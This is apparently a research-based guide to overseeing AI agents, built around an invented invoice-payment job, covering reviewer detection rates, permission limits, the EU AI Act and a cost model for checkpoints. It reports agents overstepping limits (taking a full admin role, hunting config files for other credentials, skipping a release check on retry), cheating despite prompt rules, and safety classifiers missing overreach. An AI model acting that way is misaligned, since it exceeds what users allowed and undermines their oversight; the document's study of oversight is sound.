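People's judgements also varied with the action. They blocked 79% of attempts to announce publicly that the user was travelling, but only 12% of unrequested calls to the airport, so some of the misses may be actions people didn't mind. In another group, a model approved eight harmless actions by itself and left ten decisions to the user, including all seven that went too far. Users in this group blocked 53.9% of the actions that went too far, so removing some of the routine prompts did not make people noticeably better at judging the rest. However, there were so few prompts in total that fatigue may not have been much of a problem in either group.

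### Reviewing finished work

Approving an action takes seconds, whereas a reviewer of finished work can examine the result and how the agent reached it. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, tested whether a diagram of the agent's steps helps reviewers. Twenty regular users of AI agents watched recorded runs of office tasks and judged whether the agent had completed them correctly. In some sessions they had only the chat, with its progress list and final output, and in others they could also open the diagram and inspect each step's input and output. They judged correctly in 7 of 23 sessions with the chat alone and 15 of 23 with the diagram.

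Every run contained an error, so someone who always answered "wrong" would have scored perfectly. The 30% and 65% figures are therefore detection rates and don't measure false alarms. The diagram helped much more with some errors than with others.

| Error | Caught with chat | Caught with diagram |
|---|---|---|
| The agent accepts a fictional place in a CV as being in Europe | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| The request mixes up where two groups of articles should go | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
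| The request leaves out a separate sheet for non-fiction books | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent adds old customer reviews along with the new ones | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |

The errors in the second and third rows changed the structure of the work, so the diagram showed a wrong connection or a missing branch. The fictional place was an error in the content, and the diagram gave little help in catching it. Similarly, a diagram of the invoice job could show that the agent never called the supplier, but not that it misread a digit in the account number.

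People who compared sources, such as the request and the output, were right in 17 of 23 sessions, while those who looked only at the output were right in one of ten. One person in the second group saw three CVs in the folder and three entries in the spreadsheet, and assumed the work was fine. People chose how to check, so the difference may arise because careful people were more likely to compare sources.

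*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of an agent that uses a web browser, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first study, one task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common cause was that the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. This happened six times, and three people noticed.

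The second study compared ways of summarising an agent's run. People caught 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's process and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, although each summary was tested on different tasks. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable, which suggests that a diagram can reassure people as well as inform them.

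For the third study, the researchers built the list of requirements and assumptions into a new interface and compared it with the ordinary record of the agent's steps. People who caught an error took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the ordinary record. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% without it. The averages in the paper imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface, and that accuracy rose slightly because people no longer rejected correct answers. People who missed an error were more confident with the new interface, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6.

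*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) also reports high confidence among people who missed errors. Thirty-six people with at least basic programming skills each completed six small tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but contained a hidden defect. Participants were told that these checks covered only basic functions. They found and fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

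Almost everyone did some checking, so laziness is not the main explanation. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

- In 65 of the 71 cases, people did more than run the automatic checks.
- In 40, they tested something related to the task's requirements.
- In 35, their tests produced evidence of the defect.
- In 30, they recognised what the evidence meant.

One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work might not have revealed this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should be zero. To think of that test, a reviewer has to know how such work goes wrong. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This supports the earlier suggestion to have experienced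 clerks, not just experienced users of agents, review difficult payments.

These studies differ too much to rank, but together they show how widely detection rates vary with the conditions.

| Study | Share of cases with an error | Detection rate | Correct work rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, single commands | One per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Wu and colleagues, chat only | All | 30% | Not measurable |
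| Dissanayake and colleagues, hidden defects | One third | 39% | Not reported |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, either interface | Half | 54% | 8% or less |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% | 5.9% |
| Wu and colleagues, with diagram | All | 65% | Not measurable |
| Hossain and colleagues, best screen | Half | 75.8% | 14.2% |

None of these rates reaches the 87.5% the company would need for changes to bank details. Errors were also far more common in most of these tests than in a typical month of invoices, so the higher rates may overstate how often reviewers would catch errors in practice.

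### Whether agents make oversight harder

Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewers do badly partly because of how companies design agents. Users have to supervise the agent as well as use it for their own work, usually by answering repeated approval requests. Companies mostly measure success by speed and completed tasks, and treat the user's ability to supervise as a separate matter. Passi and Singh make a similar argument in a publication from the research institute Data & Society, but Passi is also one of Mitchell's coauthors, so the two sources are not independent.

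Passi and Singh set out four conditions for effective oversight. The user has to know what the agent can and cannot do, see enough of its actions, have real control over it and be able to intervene in time. They find that developers concentrate on intervention because adding a pause button is easier than giving a usable account of the agent's work. Without that account, users may not notice that something is wrong, so they would have no reason to press the button.

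Records of agents' work are often too long to help a reviewer. In one example, five agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to find which two US cities where presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east. A correct answer can also hide a bad method. In the biology laboratory that Passi and Singh studied, an agent had to average the speeds of a group of fruit flies. It used the speed of one fly instead, and the result passed the test because that fly happened to move at about the average speed.

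Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. Developers use people's approvals to train and evaluate agents, so if tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident summaries that are easy to skim. Errors would then be even harder to notice. They do not demonstrate this loop in a deployed agent.

They answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. Another objection is that better tools will solve the problem. They agree that tools are part of the solution, but point out that explanations can increase misplaced trust. The third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues supports this reply, since a better interface raised people's confidence without helping them catch more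 errors.

Their strongest claim, that overseeing agents erodes the skills oversight needs, has less support. It rests on research into automation and other uses of AI, such as essay writing, and on users' own accounts. None of the experiments described above followed reviewers for months. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants improved within a single session, fixing 28% of hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. The feedback may explain the improvement, though practice could also have helped.

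Anthropic's data from February 2026 offer some support for the view that people adapt. As described earlier, experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer actions one by one but interrupt the agent more often. If they had merely become complacent, we might expect them to interrupt less.

Part of the rise in interruptions could reflect the change of method, because someone who is asked to approve each action can stop the agent by saying no, while someone who has switched approvals off has to interrupt it. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some of the shift to automatic approval may also have been people changing the settings to suit themselves. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, which could mean that the agent needed less correction or that people paid less attention. Anthropic's data show that experienced users supervise differently,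 but they leave out the errors that nobody interrupted, so they can't provide a detection rate or show whether those users supervise better.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to monitor for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, and intervene in, override or disregard what the system does. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

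The Act sets no minimum detection rate. Mitchell and colleagues object that rules of this kind describe what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether they realistically can. For example, making reviewers aware of automation bias does not guarantee they will catch more errors.

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes screening job applicants, one of the tasks in the study by Wu and colleagues, but not paying supplier invoices. As passed in 2024, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to most uses on the list, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the two dates, to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A company therefore needs to check which timetable is in force for its system.

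### Measuring detection at a real checkpoint

A company can test its own reviewers by planting known errors and counting how many they catch. Mitchell and colleagues call these errors canaries and suggest giving reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or retraining. For the invoice job, the company could send the reviewer forged requests, after making sure that the bank's system cannot pay them. It should also mix in genuine requests to count wrongful rejections.

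Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. A reviewer who catches 18 of 20 planted forgeries has a measured detection rate of 90%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 68% to 99%. Twenty forgeries would also far outnumber the genuine requests, which arrive about once every two months. A reviewer who expects forgeries will probably look harder than one who hasn't seen any for a year, so the measured rate may be too high.

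Planted errors might keep reviewers alert, but perhaps not for long. Dissanayake and colleagues also gave people tasks in which the agent's code visibly failed. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came in the next task, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers could misuse the results to judge employees. Reviewers who fear for their jobs may also start rejecting anything unusual, which would raise the detection rate but delay payments to suppliers. Interviewing reviewers about the errors they missed, as in a cognitive task analysis, would give the company a better idea of whether to change the screen, the workload or the reviewer.

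## Setting the limits of what an agent may do

Because reviewers miss many errors, the company may also want to restrict the agent so that fewer errors can do harm. The agent's scope is what it may do in a subtask without asking. It covers the data and tools the agent may use, the limits on its actions, and when it must stop.

### How a limit differs from a checkpoint

Software applies a limit to every action, whether or not anyone is watching, while a person at a checkpoint judges one particular case. For example, a rule that the bank pays only accounts on file works just as reliably when staff are busy. But a fixed rule applies regardless of the reasons for an action, so this one also blocks payments to an honest supplier's new account.

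*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes an agent's "action space", which is the set of tools, permissions and systems it can reach, from its autonomy, which depends on how often it pauses for approval. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) make a similar distinction in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. An agent with only a calculator may run all day without supervision, while one with many tools may consult its user regularly.

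An instruction in the prompt is weaker than a limit on what the agent can do, because the agent can misread or ignore the instruction. In Kouremetis's audit, some models still cheated when the prompt listed the forbidden behaviour. Telling an agent never to call a number given in a request would probably make such calls rarer, but a telephone tool that dials only numbers on file would prevent them.

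The value of a limit depends on how much of the loss it prevents. Suppose 80% of the £200 a month that the company expects to lose to forged accounts comes from calls to a number in the request. Restricting the telephone tool would cut the loss to £40. A reviewer would then have to catch 37.5% of the remaining cases to bring the loss down to £25, compared with 87.5% of all cases without the limit. The remaining cases may be harder to spot, though, since they would include those in which the forger had already changed the number on file.

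### From a subtask to its scope

Each of the four parts of an HTA subtask supplies one term of the scope:

- The goal sets what counts as done.
- The input sets the preconditions for starting.
- The action sets the tools, data and amounts.
- The feedback sets the evidence the agent needs before moving on.

The plan rules add the conditions for stopping.

Anthropic has reported incidents that show what can happen when one of these terms is missing. In one, somebody asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing, and the agent chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. An automatic check caught the mismatch. The broader role would have passed a test of whether the new user could read the bills, so the goal also has to state what the user must not be able to do.

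Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes cases where other terms were missing. When a user said "cancel my job", the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Requiring the exact job number as a precondition would have stopped it. Another agent got a login error and searched configuration files for other credentials, which a limit on the action should rule out. A third tried to release software, failed a preliminary check and tried again with an option that skips the check, so it went on without the evidence that the feedback was supposed to provide.

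The next table gives a full scope for subtask 4, changing supplier bank details. It uses remedies from the earlier analyses, and the figures are illustrative.

| Subtask | Done when | May start when | The agent may | Evidence needed to go on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **4.1 Read the request** | One record holds the supplier and the new account number | An invoice or message asks for payment into a different account | Read the mailbox and supplier file; write one request record | The number agrees with the form the supplier filled in |
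| **4.2.1 Find the contact's number** | The record holds a number for a known contact | The request record is complete | Read the contact details on file and their edit history | Nobody edited the number in the 90 days before the request |
| **4.2.2 Ask the contact** | The contact has confirmed or denied the change | The number has passed the 90-day test | Prepare the case for the bookkeeper, who makes the call | The bookkeeper has entered the answer and the account number the contact read out |
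| **4.3 Write the new details** | The file shows the confirmed account, and nothing else in it has changed | The bookkeeper has entered a confirmation | Change one account field for one supplier; put that supplier's scheduled payments on hold | The file agrees with the bookkeeper's entry, and no payment to the old account is due to go out |

The agent stops, keeps the old details and holds the invoice if the contact denies the change or does not answer within five working days. It also stops if the number fails the 90-day test, or if an unusual third request arrives in one month. In each case it tells the bookkeeper.

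The bookkeeper enters the contact's answer because the agent's log is poor evidence that a call took place. *The Ineliminable Anchor* argues that if two runs leave the same record but differ in what happened, nobody who reads only the record can tell them apart. A note that the contact has confirmed the change looks the same whether the agent called the supplier, the forger or nobody, and a second model reading the same log could not tell either.

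The table limits the agent only if the software enforces it. If the agent's login lets it write anywhere in the supplier file, or enter confirmations under the bookkeeper's name, the table is only a list of instructions.

### The four stages of automation

An agent can do part of a subtask and leave the rest to a person. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide what a machine can take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and acting. The degree of automation can differ at each stage. At the deciding stage, for example, a machine might offer options, go ahead unless a person objects, or decide alone. These levels go back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978 for the remote control of undersea equipment.

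Three subtasks of the invoice job might divide up as follows.

| Subtask | Acquiring information | Analysing it | Deciding | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2 Match the invoice** | Agent | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| **3 Resolve a mismatch** | Agent | Agent suggests the likely cause | Agent up to £20; above that, the employee who placed the order | Agent writes to the supplier |
| **4 Change bank details** | Agent reads the request and the file; bookkeeper calls the contact | Agent compares accounts, dates and past payments | Bookkeeper | Agent updates the file |

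In subtask 4 the work passes from the agent to a person and back. The bookkeeper makes the decision but depends on the agent's analysis. If the agent leaves out the date someone last edited the contact's number, the bookkeeper may unknowingly call a forger. The first two stages therefore need limits and tests too, even though no money leaves the company's account until the last stage.

Parasuraman and his coauthors present the model as an objective basis for deciding what to automate and how far. Two sceptical human factors researchers, Jamieson and Skraaning, write that in twenty years of realistic simulator studies of process control, human factors models have been of little use in predicting performance. The four stages are a good way to list the options for a subtask, but a company would still have to test how well its bookkeeper performs under each option.

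### One level for a whole agent

Most recent scales for AI agents give a single level to the whole system. Feng and colleagues define five levels by the role of the user:

- **L1, operator:** the user directs the work and the agent helps on request.
- **L2, collaborator:** the user and the agent share the planning and the work.
- **L3, consultant:** the agent leads but asks for the user's expertise and preferences.
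- **L4, approver:** the agent involves the user only when it can't continue alone or needs approval for a consequential action.
- **L5, observer:** the user can watch the agent or shut it down, but cannot otherwise intervene.

Under one proposal, an independent body would certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its tools and environment. The developer would have to renew the certificate if either changed.

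No single level fits the whole invoice agent. L4 suits payments, where the bookkeeper approves only the large ones, but an L4 certificate would be too permissive for confirming a change of bank details, which a person does. An L1 certificate would be safe for that task, but it would require the bookkeeper to direct forty matches a month.

Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level by running it first without help, then adding user involvement until it reaches a chosen success rate. But a success rate doesn't measure how serious each error is, so an agent could be given a high level even if it mishandles the rare requests that matter most.

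*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework from the oil company ExxonMobil that rates what a system can do separately from what it may do. Both ratings have five levels, and the first limits how high the second can be. The company keeps two of its systems one level below that limit. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data, and a person supervises it because a bad repair could corrupt other data. The other helps engineers interpret about 20,000 field reports a year. It only gives advice, because nobody can check its answers against an independent source and a wrongly sized part can't be replaced once it is down a well.

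These are good reasons for caution, but they apply to particular actions. Finding a gap in the data does no damage, while repairing it might. Zheng and colleagues partly allow for this. A supervisor approves only the consequential actions of the first system, and they expect that some workflows in the second could move up a level separately. They describe the data repairs as reversible, but they also warn that a bad one can lower data quality without anyone noticing, in which case nobody would know to reverse it.

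Other recent work rates each task separately. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report by the developers of a model for mathematics and search, nine contributors used a five-level scale to rate how much of 11 kinds of work agents could take on. The team put running experiments and deployment at level 4, designing model architectures and learning algorithms at level 2, and the other seven tasks at level 3. Only one of the 99 individual ratings was a 5. The team concluded that a single level would not describe the whole workflow well. But the ratings are the developers' opinions of what agents can do, and a company would need error rates and costs to decide what to permit.

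*The Ineliminable Anchor*, an October 2026 proposal, goes down to stages of a task. An "anchor" is a point where outside information or a standard that people have authorised enters an autonomous system. The proposal grades each stage as high, medium or low on four dimensions:

- how well somebody can verify the output
- how long or irreversible the chain of actions is
- how far people disagree about the goal
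- how much accountability the decision carries

The grades lead to five tiers of oversight, and one task can span several. For a coding agent, an automatic check may be enough to show that the code compiles, while the release may need a signature from an accountable person. In the invoice job, comparing the ledger with the bank statement would fall under automatic verification. A payment to a new account would need a check beforehand because it may be irreversible.

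This fits a task tree much better than assigning one level to each agent. Its weakness is that the grades leave out how often an error happens and how much harm it does, so two stages with the same grades could differ a hundredfold in expected loss. The proposal describes the grades as qualitative judgements and does not test whether different people would assign the same ones.

### How scope widens in use

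Users may later loosen limits that were carefully chosen. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule by June 2026 that let the agent run shell commands without asking, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Of these rules, 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% covered interpreters such as Python, which run whatever code the agent writes. Anthropic considers these seemingly narrow interpreter rules essentially equivalent to allowing everything, because a Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger.

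Anthropic does not specify whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. If they are shares of all active users, almost half of these users had given the agent nearly unlimited permission; if they are shares of those with a rule, the figure is about a quarter. At some point, 62% of users had turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Some of these people may work in isolated environments where broad permissions do little harm.

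The likely cause is that each new rule saves the user a prompt, and nobody has a pressing reason to delete old ones. The same could happen in the invoice job. If a supplier changes banks while the bookkeeper is on holiday, a colleague might make a one-time exception and let the agent enter the confirmation itself, and the permission could still be there a year later. An expiry date on every exception would prevent this. The company could also compare the scope with the agent's logs every few months and remove permissions the agent has never used.

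Claude Code's auto mode sets aside the broad permission rules it recognises and keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a code-formatting tool. Anthropic admits that its list of broad rules is incomplete. Most other actions go to the classifier, whose detection rate in the August experiment was much higher than the human testers'. But the classifier assesses each action, so it works more like an automatic checkpoint than a limit.

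The classifier can also be wrong about what the user has allowed. In Anthropic's tests of an early version, it let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

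### Whether a narrow scope makes an agent useless

People use agents partly because agents can handle situations nobody planned for, and tight limits could remove that advantage. Anthropic describes a version of this problem with sandboxes, which isolate an agent from everything it could damage. Sandboxes are safe, but somebody has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation.

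How much flexibility the agent loses depends on what the limits restrict. Luo and Leon-Garcia propose an "envelope" of permitted behaviour within which the agent is free to reason and plan. For example, an agent matching invoices could choose its own method but be unable to change an order or make a payment. Their prototype implements some of the mechanisms, so software can enforce at least part of such an envelope, but they leave open how much useful work it would block.

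*An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) distinguishes four kinds of authority: to carry out a task, to break it into subtasks, to start new tasks, and to change who takes part or which constraints apply. For matching, the company could grant the first two and withhold the others. The agent could then choose how to find a match but would have no authority to take on the new task of correcting the purchase order.

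Resolving a mismatch is harder. A supplier might offer a credit note, a second delivery or a discount on the next order, and any list of permitted solutions would be incomplete. If every unlisted solution went to the bookkeeper, the agent would save little time. Limiting what the agent can commit the company to would work better. The agent could read anything relevant and draft any reply, but could not accept a difference of more than £20.

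A limit also does not have to end the run. When auto mode blocks an action, it instructs the agent to find a safer way, and the user has to step in only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. This lets the agent keep working but also gives it several chances to find a gap in the rules, so the company should review the blocked attempts from time to time.

Anthropic reports that on its plans for teams and large companies, users of auto mode complete about 25% more code changes than other users. The two groups may differ in other ways. Auto mode also still blocks dangerous actions, so the figure is better evidence of how much interruptions slow work than of how much limits do. But limits can cause interruptions too. If the bank's cap on payments is so low that thirty of the forty invoices need approval, somebody will probably raise it, perhaps by too much.

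### Free, limited, checked or kept for a person

A company can let an agent do a subtask without restrictions if the likely errors would do little harm and somebody will notice them in time to correct them. A limit works if somebody can define the acceptable cases in advance using conditions that software can test, such as whether an account is on file. Checkpoints are for cases where software can't tell good actions from bad ones but a person with the right evidence can, and where there are few enough cases for that person to examine each one properly.

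Some work should stay with a person because it depends on evidence the agent can't reliably supply, knowledge nobody has written down, or authority the company does not want to delegate. *The Ineliminable Anchor* includes goal-setting and decisions that legally need a responsible person's signature in this group. But people make mistakes too. A clerk can call the phone number in a forged request, so the rule to call only numbers on file should apply to clerks as well as agents.

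| Part of the invoice job | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Matching invoices to orders | Free, with read-only access to orders | A wrong match costs about £40 |
| Accepting a price difference | Limited to £20; the employee who placed the order decides above that | Small differences are common, and large ones need an explanation |
| Scheduling payments | Limited to accounts on file and the matched amount; checked if large | Software can compare numbers, and there are only about four large payments a month |
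| Changing a contact's telephone number | Kept for a person | A false number would defeat the later call |
| Confirming new bank details | Kept for a person | The evidence has to come from outside the agent's record |
| Recording payments | Free | The month-end comparison reveals errors |

It makes sense to look for a limit before adding a checkpoint, because a limit works however tired the reviewer is. For cases that a limit can't cover, whether a checkpoint is worth adding depends on the share of errors the reviewer would catch and the cost of the reviewer's time.

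A team can change an agent's limits on a subtask as evidence accumulates. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) recommends that teams explicitly decide and record how much autonomy an agent has for each class of work. In its example, an agent installs routine software updates by itself but needs an approved plan and step-by-step review for any change to the login system. After a quarter in which the updates caused no incidents and two login changes raised serious questions, the team relaxes the limits on updates and keeps the strict limits on login changes. A quarter without incidents is stronger evidence if the agent installed more updates. By the rule of three, thirty updates without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of 10%.

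## Choosing where to put the checkpoints

Once a company has used software to limit the agent's actions where it can, it has to decide which of the remaining actions a person should check. It can compare what each checkpoint would save with what it would cost, using each error's p and c from the risk ranking, and the detection rate d from tests of reviewers.

### What a checkpoint is worth

If an agent makes an error with probability p and the error costs c, a reviewer who catches a share d of such errors saves p × d × c on average. But each review costs r in the reviewer's time, and the reviewer sometimes stops correct work. If the reviewer does this to a share f of correct cases, and each wrongful stop costs s, the net value of the checkpoint is:

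V = p × d × c − r − (1 − p) × f × s

The checkpoint is worth having if V is positive. c is only the loss that someone can still avoid at that point, so it excludes money that has already left the company for good.

Under the p × c criterion, an analyst stops breaking down a subtask once the probability of an error multiplied by its cost is acceptably low. That product is also the most that any check on the error could save. If it is less than the cost of a review, even a perfect reviewer would not be worth the money.

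Factories have long used a simpler version of this rule, which assumes a perfect inspector (d = 1) and no wrongful stops. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains the statistician W. Edwards Deming's rule that a factory should inspect every incoming part if the share of defective parts exceeds the cost of one inspection divided by the cost of a later repair, and otherwise inspect none. In one of Deming's examples, a television maker paid $0.30 to test each circuit. Only 15 in 100,000 were defective, and each defect cost $30 to repair, so a test saved less than half a cent on average.

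In another example, a department store could check a transaction for $0.25. One in a thousand transactions contained a mistake, which cost $500 to correct later. Checking a transaction would therefore avoid an average of $0.50 in correction costs, so under Deming's rule, the store should check them all. If a person does the checking, this holds only if they catch more than half of the mistakes.

The rule for agents makes several assumptions:

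- Stopping the error prevents all of c. An agent that finds another route after a refusal would reduce the saving.
- The reviewer catches costly errors as often as cheap ones.
- p counts only the errors that other safeguards would let through.
- The checkpoint has no effect on the rest of the work, including other checkpoints.
- The company cares only about average losses. A small firm that couldn't survive losing £20,000 should give that loss more weight.

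### The rule applied to the invoice job

Suppose the agent changes bank details, schedules large payments and matches invoices by itself, with no limits in the software. The table uses the invented values of p and c from earlier and ignores wrongful stops. The review costs are also invented, based on ten, eight and four minutes of a bookkeeper's time at £30 an hour.

| What the reviewer checks | p × c | Cost of review | Net value at d = 0.6 | Net value at d = 0.136 | Lowest d that pays |
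|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A change of bank details | £400 | £5 | +£235.00 | +£49.40 | 1.25% |
| A large payment | £15 | £4 | +£5.00 | −£1.96 | 27% |
| A match between invoice and order | £1.20 | £2 | −£1.28 | −£1.84 | None |

The two detection rates are illustrative. The lower one comes from Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, and the higher one is close to the rate at which people in Yan's study blocked an assistant's unwanted actions. Neither tested bookkeepers checking payments.

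The company can decide about two of the checks without measuring its reviewer's detection rate, because checking bank details is worth its cost at either rate and checking matches isn't worth it at either. Whether to check large payments depends on d, which can vary a lot even on the same tasks. One group in Yan's study wrote their own permission rules beforehand and rejected only a third of the unwanted actions that the assistant asked them about. At that rate, checking a large payment would gain the company about £1.

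Wrongful stops could easily cancel such a small gain. People in Yan's study who reviewed every action refused 5.9% of the necessary ones. If the bookkeeper refused necessary actions at the same rate, the £5 gain on a large payment would disappear once a wrongful stop cost more than about £85, for example in late fees. For a change of bank details, a wrongful stop would have to cost about £4,000 to cancel the gain.

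Software limits also reduce a checkpoint's value. If a telephone tool that dials only numbers on file prevents 80% of the loss from forged accounts, p × c falls from £400 to £80. At d = 0.6, the check is then worth £43 instead of £235. The check is still worth having, but a company that added up the full value of both safeguards would count some of the savings twice.

### Checkpoints compete for attention

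A checkpoint that is worth its cost on its own can still make the whole arrangement worse, because each extra review may leave the reviewer less attentive to the others. If the bookkeeper's detection rate fell from 17% to 5%, as the testers' did over a long session in Anthropic's experiment, the value of checking a change of bank details would drop from £63 to £15. Before adding a checkpoint, the company should therefore subtract the value the existing ones would lose from the value of the new one. The loss may be smaller for a bookkeeper who spreads forty reviews over a month than for a tester who does them in one sitting.

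Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this trade-off with 125 actions of the kind coding agents take. Fixed rules scored the risk of the clear cases, and a language model scored the ambiguous ones. The system sent every action above a chosen score to a reviewer. Turan assumed that the reviewer made no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, then became two percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. Sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending 64% of the actions let 42% of the dangerous ones through, even though some of those never reached the reviewer. Because Turan assumed the fatigue and did not measure it in people, the result shows that more review can be less safe, but not how much review is best.

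A busy reviewer's time also costs more than their wage, because other work has to wait. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team that reviews AI output and also repairs the errors it misses. Other things being equal, the average wait is proportional to:

ρ / (1 − ρ)

ρ is the share of the team's time that is already taken. The factor is 1 when the team is busy half the time and 9 when it is busy 90% of the time. Bartolucci and Vivo conclude that an overloaded team should reasonably check fewer outputs and spend less time on each. In the invoice job, the £4 check on a large payment could stop being worthwhile at the end of the month, when the bookkeeper has other deadlines.

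They also assume that each extra minute of review catches fewer errors than the one before, which suggests dividing the reviewer's time unevenly. Suppose doubling the time on a review catches 60% of the errors that would otherwise be missed, raising d from 0.6 to 0.84. The net value of checking a change of bank details would rise from £235 to £326, while the net value of checking a large payment would fall from £5 to £4.60, so the bookkeeper should spend the extra time on the bank details.

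Checking every step can be poor value even if the checker never gets tired. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) tested an automatic checker that picked the best of several proposed actions at each step of a coding agent's work. The agent solved 75.5% of its tasks without the checker. With the checker and five proposals per step, it solved 76.0% but cost 2.32 times as much.

### When to check

A check should come after there is evidence of the error, so that a reviewer can catch it, and before the effect becomes irreversible, so that stopping the agent still helps. Waiting often raises d, because evidence accumulates, but it lowers c as more of the damage becomes permanent.

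The next table shows this for a forged change of bank details, with invented detection rates and £5 per review.

| When the reviewer checks | d | Loss still avoidable | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the agent reads the request | 0.1 | £20,000 | £35 |
| Before the agent saves the new account, with the old account and the source of the telephone number on the screen | 0.6 | £20,000 | £235 |
| Just before payment, with only the invoice and the supplier file on the screen | 0.1 | £20,000 | £35 |
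| The day after payment, by asking the supplier whether the money arrived | 0.9 | £4,000 | £67 |

The supplier's answer is the best evidence, but by the time it arrives, the company can recover only part of the money. Evidence can also disappear. In the third row, the invoice and the supplier file both show the forger's account, so comparing them no longer reveals a mismatch.

An example from Henderson and Hunter shows what a reviewer needs to check just before a dangerous action. Pipeline operators clean or inspect a pipe by sending a device called a pig through it, then remove the pig through the door of a chamber called a pig trap. Opening this door is a critical step because the chamber could still be under pressure. It is safe only if somebody has already isolated the trap from the pipeline, released the pressure, purged the trap and confirmed its condition. A supervisor should check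 these earlier steps just before the door opens, because checking only that the operator is at the right door would miss the danger. For this reason, Henderson and Hunter begin their analysis with the whole job of removing the pig.

A payment to a recently changed account is similar. The bookkeeper needs to know whether the payment matches the file, but also who changed the account, whom they called and where the number came from. Such reviews are hard. In the approval experiment by Hossain and colleagues, clearer statements of an action's effect did not help people catch violations that depended on several earlier steps. The researchers suggest showing these steps in a compact diagram or a step-by-step derivation, but they haven't tested either. The company could instead have the bookkeeper check each change of bank details when it happens, then lock the confirmed account so the agent cannot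 edit it. The bookkeeper would then not have to review the account's history again for later payments.

### How often to check a long task

On a long task, one check may not be enough. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) studied how often an agent should ask its user to confirm its work. They first watched eight people use three commercial agents for tasks such as booking a trip or turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. When the result was wrong, people usually looked through the steps from the beginning, told the agent how to correct the first mistake, and waited while it redid everything after that point.

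The researchers turned this pattern into a model of the user's time. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. The expected time to finish the task is:

T(i, j) = t(confirm) + P(no error) × T(j) + Σ P(first error at step m) × [t(diagnose) + t(correct) + t(redo) + T(m − 1)]

The sum covers every step m from i + 1 to j. T(j) is the shortest expected time from step j to the end. If there is no error, the user only spends time confirming. If the first error is at step m, the user also has to find and correct it, wait for the agent to redo steps m to j, and then finish the task. A program works backwards from the last step and chooses the checks that minimise the total expected time.

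The best schedule puts checks closer together where the agent is less reliable and further apart where confirming takes longer. In a simulated 16-step task, the best schedule had a check after almost every step if the agent got 70% of steps right, but only one check, at the end, if it got 99% right.

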